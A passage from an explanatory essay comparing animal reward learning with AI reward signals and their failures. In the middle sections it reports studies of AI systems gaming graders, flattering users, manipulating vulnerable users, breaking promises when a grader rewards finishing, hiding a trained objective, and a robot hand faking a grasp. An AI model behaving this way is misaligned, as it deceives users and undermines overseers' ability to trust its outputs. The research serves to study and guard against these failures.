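The two are almost the same at first. After about 17 doses, the ordinary reward contributes no more error, but the surge keeps adding 0.005 per dose. If the surge were added to the error with no minimum, the value would settle at 1.025, and the drug would be only a slightly better reward. With the minimum, the value keeps rising, and each correction takes it further from what the drug is worth.

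Redish made several predictions from this. A drug should produce dopamine twice, at the cue and again when the drug arrives, whereas a fully expected natural reward produces it only at the cue. Paul Phillips and colleagues had already seen the double response in rats that took cocaine. Users should also be less sensitive to the price of drugs than to the price of ordinary rewards, and their sensitivity should fall further with experience. Finally, drugs should not show blocking, because the drug would always produce a positive error, so even a redundant cue would gain value.

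The prediction that blocking would not occur with addictive drugs has held up poorly. *Generalized cue reactivity in rat dopamine neurons after opioids* (Lehmann, Miller and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which it did occur. It also cites one in which rats pressed a lever less after receiving a smaller dose than they expected, which suggests that prediction errors for drugs can be negative. Animals given a choice often prefer even modest amounts of food to a drug, though a drug value that grew without limit should eventually exceed the value of any food.

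Their own experiments tested the central claim, that dopamine neurons come to respond more to drug cues than to other cues. Rats heard one tone before sugar water and another before an infusion of remifentanil, a short-acting opioid. The 21 recorded dopamine neurons responded about equally to the two tones, although the rats would work harder for the drug. But neurons in drug-exposed rats responded more strongly to the sugar, to its tone and even to a tone that predicted nothing than neurons in rats that had never had the drug. In a second experiment, with water as the natural reward, they again found stronger responses to both kinds of cue.

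The drug may therefore distort what an animal learns about everything around it, not only about the drug. The researchers tested an opioid in male rats, whereas Redish based his model on cocaine, so the double dopamine response could still matter for some drugs. Redish thought it highly unlikely that values grow without limit, and showed that they stay finite if dopamine becomes 1% less effective with each dose. *Disordered gambling* raises a further difficulty, because gambling can become addictive without any drug, so a drug-induced surge cannot be necessary for addiction.

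### Evolution as the slow corrector

An animal cannot tell from any internal signal whether its innate signals serve it well. Evolution corrects those signals, because animals whose signals mislead them leave fewer descendants.

In 1991 David Ackley and Michael Littman simulated creatures that looked for food and avoided predators on a grid. Each creature inherited an evaluator that stayed fixed for life and a policy that learned from changes in the evaluator's output. Ackley and Littman didn't specify what the evaluators should value, but creatures whose evaluators taught them bad habits tended to die before reproducing. Populations with both learning and evolution were more likely to survive to the end of the simulation than populations with only one.

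In a much longer run, one successful population eventually died out. Before that, its creatures had evolved an inborn tendency to approach food, and the genes for judging food had begun to drift because survival no longer depended on learning that food was good. Evolution had kept the evaluator accurate only while its mistakes made the creatures less likely to survive.

Gwern Branwen's essay on evolution as a backstop for reinforcement learning treats this as a general pattern, in which a fast learner works from convenient stand-ins and a slow, wasteful process evaluates it by real outcomes. One example is a company. Its managers plan by internal measures, but it goes bankrupt if those measures drift too far from what customers will pay for. Another example is pain. People born unable to feel it know that injuries are harmful, yet they injure themselves repeatedly and often die young.

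The outer process corrects a mistake more slowly when the mistake does less harm. In the simplest model of selection, a gene whose carriers leave 1% more offspring takes about 460 generations to spread from 1% of a population to half of it. For humans that is more than 11,000 years. Chemists discovered saccharin in 1879, only about six generations ago, so people rely on learning from signals from the gut to cope with it.

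### When labels differ from intent

In AI, developers, rather than evolution, choose the source of the ground truth and withdraw systems that turn out badly. The ground truth is usually a human label, which can differ from what people want.

Gao and colleagues name this gap as the main limitation of their experiments on overoptimisation. One of their examples is a simulated robot hand that was trained to grasp a ball using human judgements of video clips. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to grasp it. More labels from the same camera angle would have kept rewarding this trick. The researchers who trained the hand fixed the problem by adding lines to the scene that helped the judges see depth.

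In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues measured a similar effect in language models. They trained models with RLHF to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, and people with limited time judged the results. Training made the models' wrong answers more convincing without making the models more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programs.

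Retraining the reward model between rounds would not have helped, because it fits the scores to the labels without correcting the labels. Replacing the human labelers introduces other errors. Wang and colleagues point out in their survey of reward hacking that an AI judge passes on its own blind spots. A program that checks only final answers gives a lucky guess with invented reasoning the same reward as a sound derivation.

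### GPT-4o in April 2025

A well-documented case of a faulty training signal in a widely used product is an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, whose relative weights shape the model's behaviour. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data.

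OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 0.2 higher than a flattering one, and user ratings score the flattering one 0.6 higher. The frank answer gets the higher combined reward as long as ratings have less than a quarter of the total weight. Above that, training favours flattery, even if the primary signal is unchanged. OpenAI did not publish the real weights.

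The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

Before OpenAI released the update, its standard tests of behaviour generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, even though the company's published guidelines for its models discourage it. In an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares the results, users seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style than sycophancy. OpenAI followed the favourable results over the testers' impressions and released the update.

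The A/B test was a weak check on this error because its measures included thumbs ratings, users' preferences between pairs of answers, and how much people used the model. If users' ratings were biased towards agreeable answers, that bias would have raised both the training reward and the test result.

By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

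OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, and the company did not report an experiment that separated their effects, so the thumbs signal may have contributed less than people usually assume. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from the same week, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weight long-term satisfaction heavily.

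### Learning from what users do

User feedback is easy to collect and comes from the people the system is meant to serve. Its reliability depends on what users can judge when they give it.

Accepted suggestions are among the better signals. In September 2025 Cursor, which makes a code editor, described training its autocomplete model on whether programmers accepted what it proposed. The reward was 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing, so a suggestion was worth making only if its chance of acceptance was above 25%. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Programmers can judge a short completion well because they know what they were about to type. Their acceptance is weaker evidence that the code will still work a month later.

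Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can hide harm to a minority of users. In 2024 Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom rewarded manipulative answers. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable in this way, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving normally with everyone else. At that rate, a random sample of 500 conversations would contain about ten with vulnerable users.

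Retention, or whether users come back, seems to measure real value more closely. In 2023 Chai Research, which runs a chatbot app, reported that selecting answers with a reward model trained on signs of user engagement made conversations up to 70% longer and raised retention by more than 30%. These figures do not measure whether the users were better off.

Two studies by Myra Cheng and colleagues, released in October 2025, suggest that user ratings and return visits may be unreliable as ground truth. About 1,600 people in total used AI answers to think through personal conflicts. Sycophantic answers made them more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated those answers higher in quality, trusted them more and were more willing to use the system again. In this case, a developer who trained on ratings or return visits would have reinforced the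 harmful answers.

### Policies that follow the grader

A policy can exploit a faulty evaluator without representing it. A capable language model may also form beliefs about what its grader rewards and act on them. This makes a faulty grader a bigger problem, because the model may do what it believes the grader rewards even where the developers' wishes are clear.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for reward-seeking in versions of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as articles and memos. One copy learned that the grader preferred one coding style and that users, or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. If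 70% of the first copy's programs use the style it learned the grader prefers, and 30% of the second copy's programs use that same style, the copies favor the grader's preference by 40 percentage points.

They did not simply state the preferences in the prompt, because models can recognise such a prompt as a test. In one example, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote the code that users preferred.

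Across 14 coding tests, the average gap in the grader's favour grew from the early versions to the late ones, though the growth was clear on some tests and uncertain on others. Gaps between other parties, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little, so the later versions had not just become more responsive to authority in general.

They then replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could complete its task only by breaking the promise. These are the shares of attempts in which it did so:

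| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was more honest than the early one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and far less honest when it believed the opposite. The pattern held in a second test that pressured the model to falsify reports.

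The method depends on the documents changing only the intended beliefs, so Højmark and colleagues tested it on models they had trained to please a known party. It usually identified the right one, but a model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. They also examined other explanations for the trend in o3, such as later versions absorbing the documents better, and found none that accounted for it. The results come from unfinished versions without safety training and do not show how the released o3 would behave.

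If a policy follows the grader, better labels may fix its behaviour only where it expects grading. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against a fault might change a model's beliefs about what earns reward without changing its underlying preferences. Good test results would then be weak evidence of how the model behaves when it expects no grader.

### Checking the teacher

Using several signals helps if they fail for different reasons. Two independent checks that each miss 10% of bad answers will both miss only 1% of them. If both checks depend on the same users' first impressions, they could both miss close to 10%. The tongue and the gut are a good pair by this standard, but an A/B test of thumbs ratings adds little to a reward built from thumbs ratings.

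How developers combine the signals also matters. In a weighted sum, one signal's strong bias toward flattery can outweigh a moderate penalty from another. A veto, which rejects any answer that one signal scores below a threshold, prevents this but also rejects good answers that the signal wrongly scores low. Training optimizes the policy against every signal it uses, so a team should reserve at least one signal for testing.

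Slower measures can catch harm that people don't notice at first. A developer might ask users a month later whether the advice helped, or check whether accepted code is still in the project. These measures require many users and a long wait. An A/B test needs about 40,000 people in each group to reliably detect a change from 50% to 51%, and adding more users doesn't shorten the month. If someone had a hundred conversations in that month, their answer also gives little indication of which one helped. Slow measures can be misleading too. Retention takes weeks to measure, but a person who keeps coming back may have been helped or may have formed a habit. Redish's simulated drug user, for example, comes back more and more often.

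Human auditors can look for faults that no existing measure covers. But they can also miss those faults, or notice them and be overruled, as OpenAI's testers were. OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems, even when A/B tests look good.

Auditors also do better with more access. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) describe an exercise in which four teams investigated a language model that researchers had trained to exploit known biases in reward models and to conceal that it was doing so. Three teams found the hidden objective. The fourth, which could only talk to the model and had no access to its weights or training data, failed.

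Judging old comparisons again can reveal a shared bias as well as outdated labels. Suppose reviewers with plenty of time and reliable sources overturn 100 of 500 labels. If the original labellers were merely careless, about 50 of the 100 overturned labels should have favoured the more agreeable answer, give or take five. If 80 did, the labellers almost certainly shared a bias, and collecting more labels from them would strengthen that bias. The method works only where the reviewers can tell which answer was better.

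## When there is no ground truth to learn from

Reviewers can overturn a wrong label if they have something better to compare it with, but sometimes no correcting signal arrives. An animal may learn to value a cue that food has never followed, and developers may want to train a language model on questions that no person or program has judged. The evaluator then has to learn from another evaluator or from itself.

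### Learning from a cue instead of an outcome

A person bitten by a dog may start to avoid the park where people walk their dogs, although no dog has bitten them there. Psychologists study this kind of learning as *second-order conditioning*. First an animal learns that a tone means food. Then the experimenters pair a click with the tone, without food, and the animal begins to respond to the click too. Fear can spread this way after only four pairings of the two cues, according to *Understanding Associative Learning Through Higher-Order Conditioning* (Gostolupce, Lay and colleagues, 2022), while experimenters teaching pigeons about food have used 100.

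A cue such as a click can become valuable in its own right. *Preconditioned cues have no value* reports that rats worked to produce a cue if it had come before another cue that already signaled food, but not if the researchers had paired the two cues before either signaled food.

Temporal-difference learning explains how the value spreads, and it also predicts that the value won't last. Suppose the tone has a value of 1, the click has none, and every later trial consists of the click, then the tone, then no food. At a learning rate of 0.2, with no discounting, the values change as follows:

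| Unfed pairings so far | Value of tone | Value of click |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.06 |

The click gains value as long as the tone is worth more than it is. Then it follows the tone down.

In some experiments, the click comes to signal that food is not coming. Muñiz-Diez, Muñiz-Moreno and Loy (2021), in *Second-Order Conditioning and Conditioned Inhibition in Different Moments of the Same Training*, gave rats 20 sessions in which a food pellet followed a tone alone, but no food followed the tone and click together. They measured how often the rats checked the food tray during the click alone. Control rats heard the click together with a light that never predicted food. The researchers then began to follow the click with food, and took slow learning as a sign that the click had come to mean "no food".

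| Tone with food, per session | Tone and click without food, per session | Early response to the click | Click at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 2 | Above controls in sessions 1 and 6 | No sign of inhibition |
| 8 | 8 | Above controls in seven of the first 11 sessions | Inhibitory |
| 5 | 11 | Same as controls | Inhibitory |

Each group had only seven or eight rats, and the evidence for early learning in the first group comes from two sessions. The researchers also changed the numbers of both kinds of trial at once, so they could not tell which change mattered. *Do rats learn conditional independence?* describes an earlier experiment by Yin and colleagues that kept the number of fed trials constant. There too, a few pairings made the second cue excite a response and many made it inhibitory.

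Plain error-sharing, as in the Rescorla-Wagner model, explains only the late result. When the tone and click arrive together without food, they share the negative error, so the model predicts that the click's value falls below zero on the first trial and is never positive. Muñiz-Diez and colleagues favour theories that separate what an animal has learned from what it does at a given moment.

People may also need time to take account of the missing outcome. In *Second-Order Conditioning and Conditioned Inhibition*, volunteers who had to respond quickly came to treat the second cue as a cause of the outcome, while those who could take their time treated it as preventing the outcome. Several of the individual comparisons were not statistically significant. Even the hurried group judged the cue preventive when they had to reason about it, so the quick association seems to have existed alongside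 more accurate knowledge.

In all three rat experiments, food kept arriving after the tone alone, so the rats were never entirely without ground truth. Those pellets gave them a reason to notice when food didn't come.

Correcting the first cue often doesn't correct the second. Gostolupce and colleagues report that extinguishing an animal's fear of the tone usually leaves its fear of the click intact. Exceptions include cases where the two cues appeared together or were of the same kind, such as two lights. A person who has got over a fear of dogs may therefore still avoid the park. A reward model trained on another model's judgements has the same weakness, because repairing the judge afterwards doesn't change what the reward model has already learned.

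### An evaluator that trains on its own output

In Byrnes's model, innate circuitry sends a predictor's own output back to it as its training signal until an override supplies ground truth. If the circuitry never overrode the predictor, each estimate would be trained only on the next one.

Suppose a person keeps switching between two ideas, one with a predicted value of 0.9 and the other with 0.1, and no override arrives. At a learning rate of 0.2, moving from the first idea to the second lowers the first to 0.74, and moving back raises the second to 0.23. After many such moves, both values settle at about 0.46. If the second idea had started at 0.5, both would have settled at about 0.68. The prediction errors shrink to zero in either case, and at a given learning rate the final value depends only on the starting values and the order of the thoughts.

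Byrnes does not suggest that brains work like this in general. Meals eventually arrive or fail to arrive, and overrides follow. Second-order cues can also fade without an override of their own. When the tone stops, the rat is back in a quiet box, and if earlier experience has given the quiet box a low value, that value pulls the tone's value down. The self-training goes unchecked only if none of the situations it connects has ever been paired with an innate signal.

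### Imprinting: a teacher that leaves early

Soon after hatching, a chick learns to recognise and follow one particular object, usually its mother. Innate circuitry roughly guides this learning, which is called *filial imprinting*. According to *Visual Imprinting in Birds* (McCabe, 2019), chicks that have never seen anything tend to approach a head and neck with a natural arrangement of eyes and mouth. The preference is broad enough that they will also approach a stuffed polecat. Exposure then narrows the preference to one individual.

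Imprinting happens mostly in a sensitive period of a few days, which depends on thyroid hormones. *Filial Imprinting* (McCabe, 2026) reports that extra hormone cannot extend this period beyond about ten days after hatching, and that imprinting can influence behaviour at least until the start of adulthood. In one experiment it describes, chicks spent either 15 minutes or an hour with a rotating red box or blue cylinder. A day later, both groups preferred the familiar object about equally. Chicks that spent a session with the other object on the second day lost some of that preference, but they lost less if their first session had lasted an hour.

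The window for imprinting closes partly because of what the chick has learned. An imprinted chick avoids unfamiliar objects and so learns little about them. Its brain can still change, however. When chicks imprinted on a green or blue ball had prolonged exposure to the other colour, their preference reversed. In a later experiment, the first preference returned after three days of isolation. The early learning is therefore more like a default that tends to return than a fixed setting.

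A frozen reward model is more rigid than this because it does not change at all during use. Its task is also harder, because a policy in training moves towards whatever its reward model overrates, while a hen does not alter her appearance to exploit errors in her chick's idea of a mother.

The maths critic that Li and colleagues froze is a closer AI parallel, because it learned from a checking program that they then switched off. As with the chicks, longer exposure helped. On the same set of early answers, a version saved at step 200 scored a correct answer above an incorrect one 91% of the time, and the version they froze at step 800 did so 94% of the time. But the best cut-off for turning scores into verdicts ranged from 0.46 to 1.08 across nine saved versions, so before training without labels, the researchers set the cut-off using 512 fresh answers that the checker had marked.

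### Values that innate signals rarely score

The body has dedicated sensors for pain and sweetness, but not for abstract values such as the rule of law or fairness to strangers. In Byrnes's terms, an override would seldom score such values directly. Whether anything outside these values constrains them is an open question.

On one view, values such as honesty are anchored to innate signals through other people and the body. Someone who breaks a promise sees a friend's face fall and feels shame, and someone who decides that honesty is pointless loses friends and feels lonely. The link between honesty and an innate signal is indirect, but people experience such consequences often enough to keep the value in place. Most societies prize reciprocity and care for kin, which fits this view.

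The other view is that these signals mainly carry information about what people agree on. A man feels shame for refusing a duel if his community admires duelling, and for accepting one if it despises duelling, so the same innate reaction trains opposite values. When people learn only from one another's approval, their values are like those of the two ideas above, which converged on a figure without any outside check. These shared values may drift, or schools, laws and rituals may keep them stable. Celibate religious orders have lasted for centuries despite the sex drive, which suggests that culture can outweigh a strong bodily signal.

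Selection between communities is still a slower check on values. The Shakers, a Christian sect that required celibacy of every member, had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and have only a handful today. But this selection did not correct the value in the people who held it.

Neither view explains everything. Second-order cues in rats can lose their power within a few sessions, so something must keep renewing human values that last for generations, and both bodily reactions and culture could do so. A useful test would be whether values with frequent bodily consequences change less between generations than those with few. If values are anchored in bodily reactions, human labels draw on something outside the labellers' own community, and if not, they partly record what that community currently agrees on.

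### Substitutes for labels in AI

AI developers have tried several substitutes for missing labels. They differ in how much reaches training from outside the model:

| Substitute | What produces the score | What comes from outside the model |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence or majority vote | The policy's own probabilities, or its most common answer | Only the questions |
| One model that writes and judges | The policy's own ratings | Nothing more, unless developers add preference data |
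| AI feedback under written principles | A language model that compares answers | The principles |
| Weaker teacher | A smaller reward model | The labels that trained the teacher |
| Debate or assisted judging | A judge who hears arguments or criticism | The judge's verdict, and any evidence the judge can check |

Training without any outside information can still improve a model by making it use what it already knows more reliably, but it can't correct a mistake that the model makes consistently.

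### Rewarding a model for being sure

One popular reward is *self-certainty*, which measures how far the model's probabilities for the next token are from treating every token as equally likely. With a vocabulary of |V| tokens and probability p(v) for each, the score at one position is

−(1/|V|) × sum over all tokens of log(|V| × p(v))

In a vocabulary of four tokens, probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 score 0.43, and probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 score 2.08, whether or not the most likely token is correct.

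Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, trained language models on 7,500 maths problems using self-certainty and two related rewards. They proved, under simplifying assumptions, that all three rewards push a model towards less varied output. Models that had only been pretrained usually improved for about 20 steps and then declined, sometimes to below where they started. Most of the early gain came from following instructions better, with little gain in reasoning. As training went on, the models used fewer words such as "but" and "wait", which often mark a change of direction in an argument. Models already tuned to follow instructions gained little.

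The reward itself gives no warning of the decline. In two runs that Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, self-certainty rose while accuracy on held-out maths problems fell to zero. Their remedy rewards an answer only if the model was surer of it than of at least three-quarters of its other answers to the same problem. To count as surer, an answer has to win at enough different levels of certainty, from its most confident tokens to its least. They compared the methods by average accuracy on 12 mathematics and science tests:

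| Reward during training | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 24.7% | 24.0% | 39.2% |
| Average self-certainty | 24.9% | 34.5% | 43.5% |
| Majority vote | 27.1% | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Selective self-certainty | 26.2% | 39.2% | 45.3% |
| True answers | 27.6% | 36.1% | 43.8% |

Selective self-certainty beat training on true answers in two of the three models. If anything, the comparison puts it at a disadvantage, because its results come from the end of training, while those for the other rewards come from the version with the best validation accuracy. Choosing that version requires true answers. These small models evidently already had much of the ability to solve such problems, and a well-designed internal signal was enough to bring it out.

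Majority voting samples many answers to a question from a model and rewards the most common one. This rewards the right answer if 60% of the answers are right. But if 40% are right and 50% share the same mistake, training makes that mistake more common.

### One model as writer and judge

The survey of reward hacking by Wang and colleagues warns that a model often can't learn to judge reliably from its own ratings alone. It bases this warning on *URPO* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which trained a single 7-billion-parameter model both to write answers and to rate them. For open-ended requests, the model wrote several answers and was rewarded according to its own ratings. To teach it to rate, the researchers showed it answers with a known ranking and rewarded it for agreeing with that ranking. The rest of the training used maths and coding problems with checkable answers.

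They then tested how often each version picked the better of two answers:

| Version | Accuracy as a judge |
|---|---|
| Before training | 57.2% |
| Own ratings and checkable problems, no preference data | 62.4% |
| Preference data and own ratings, no checkable problems | 84.7% |
| Preference data and checkable problems, no own ratings | 85.2% |
| Separate reward model trained on preference data | 83.6% |

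Without preference data, the model scored 48.9% on the difficult chat comparisons, no better than guessing, and judged safety worse than before training. Training on checkable problems and its own ratings raised its overall accuracy by about five points, while training on preference data plus either of those raised it by at least 27. The version that never rated its own answers judged about as well as the one that did, so a model can become a good judge without rating its own answers.

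Self-rating did improve the model's writing. With all three kinds of data, it scored 44.8 on a test of following instructions, compared with 42.2 for the same model trained with a separate frozen reward model. So a model whose judgments are grounded in outside preferences can use them to improve its own writing.

Wang and colleagues call human preference data a strict prerequisite, which is a stronger claim than the experiment supports. Lu, Wang and colleagues limit their claim to models that start from pretraining alone. The known rankings they used also came partly from other AI systems. The model needed a judgement from outside itself, but the experiment does not establish that a human had to make it.

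### AI feedback under written principles

Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced *Constitutional AI* in 2022. A model first criticises and rewrites its own answers according to written principles, and the developers train it on the rewritten versions. It then writes pairs of answers, and an AI judge replaces human comparisons by picking the answer in each pair that better fits the principles.

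People still supply the principles. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), Anthropic's first constitution drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, among other sources. But a principle such as "choose the less harmful answer" settles little by itself, because the judge has to decide what counts as harmful in, for example, a question about fasting. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes the judge as supplying evidence about what the words mean, drawn from its pretraining text.

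That text records human judgement, but the policy usually learned from much the same text. AI feedback can still match human feedback on summarisation and dialogue, according to the statistical survey by Liu and colleagues, and *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) reports that it worked even when judge and policy started from the same model. A likely reason is that models often judge better than they write. *Grad2Reward* (2026) relies on this, using a frozen copy of the initial policy as the judge. Such feedback uses a model's ability to recognise good answers to teach the policy to produce them, and should stop helping once the judge can no longer recognise improvements in the policy's answers.

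The principles can be weak ground truth too. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people endorse abstract principles they have never seriously considered. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) applies his finding to constitutions and proposes a test: ask people about the same principle in different words. If more of them support "AI should be honest" than "AI should not deceive users", the constitution partly reflects how its principles were worded.

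Researchers have begun to offset an AI judge's biases by combining many AI labels with a small number of careful human ones. Liu and colleagues cite work that gives conditions under which this combination recovers human preferences. A few hundred human labels may be too few to train a reward model, but they can show the direction of an AI judge's bias.

### Weak teachers and strong students

People may one day have to supervise systems whose work they can't judge well. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a way to study this problem using only models, called *weak-to-strong generalisation*. A small model learns from true labels and then labels new examples for a larger one. If the larger model outperforms the smaller one, it must have used knowledge of its own.

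Most tests used the same kind of data for training and testing. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether the gains hold for different preferences. They used three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. For each dataset, they trained small reward models, of 1 or 1.7 billion parameters, on the true labels for half of the data. They used these teachers' labels for the other half to train students of 8 billion parameters, then tested each student on its own dataset and on the others of the same type.

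A student's gain over its teacher on its training dataset did not reliably predict its gains on other datasets. One Llama student beat its teacher by 3.1 percentage points on the harmlessness dataset it had trained on, but only matched it on another. A different Llama student gained 1.7 points on its own helpfulness dataset, 5.8 on a second dataset and 0.6 on a third.

Students did worse on unfamiliar datasets mainly because their training labels came from other datasets, not because those labels were weak. On their own datasets, students trained in the standard way scored about 1 point below the best that a model of their size could do with true labels. On unfamiliar datasets they scored 6.4 points below it, and weak supervision accounted for only about 1.2 of those points. Students trained on true labels from the wrong dataset still lost the other 5.2. A better teacher would not have recovered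 those 5.2 points, but some labels from the unfamiliar datasets might have.

Le and colleagues reduced the loss with a penalty that keeps the student's internal representations close to those of a frozen copy of the pretrained model. The penalty raised the 0.6-point gain to 4.4 points and gave the best or joint best result in 41 of 60 comparisons. One Qwen student still scored 2.6 points below its teacher on an unfamiliar dataset. The datasets differ in prompts, answers and labelling rules all at once, so the researchers could not separate the effects of these differences. They also tested accuracy on fixed pairs of answers and did not train policies against the students.

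A strong student adds its pretrained knowledge to what it learns from the teacher, but the teacher learned what people prefer from true labels. The experiments therefore test how far existing ground truth can be extended. They can't show what would happen on questions for which nobody has ever been able to provide ground truth.

### Debate and assisted judging

The remaining approach keeps a judge but makes the judging easier. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training two AI systems to argue for opposing answers while a person decides which one won. They hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than telling a convincing one. If so, a judge who could not answer the question alone could still pick out the honest side.

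Akbir Khan and colleagues tried a version of this in 2024 with questions about long stories. Only the debaters could read the story, but the judges could see which quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate and 60% without one. Language model judges did so 76% and 48% of the time, respectively. Later that year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate on a wider range of tasks. Debate helped when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. When both had the same information, it gave mixed results compared with letting the judge answer directly.

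Debate thus seems to work best when it brings evidence to a judge who can check it. A single assistant can do the same by writing criticisms. In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found that people noticed about 50% more flaws in summaries when they had a model's criticisms to consider. The criticisms pointed them to things in the text they could check themselves.

Neither method helps much if the judge can't confirm the decisive point. A debater trained to win may learn what persuades the judge, just as the models in Wen's experiments learned to make wrong answers more convincing. In the story experiment, genuine quotations limited how much a debater could mislead the judge. In a dispute about whether a policy will harm people in ten years, the judge has nothing comparable to look up, so the verdict depends on what the judge already believes.
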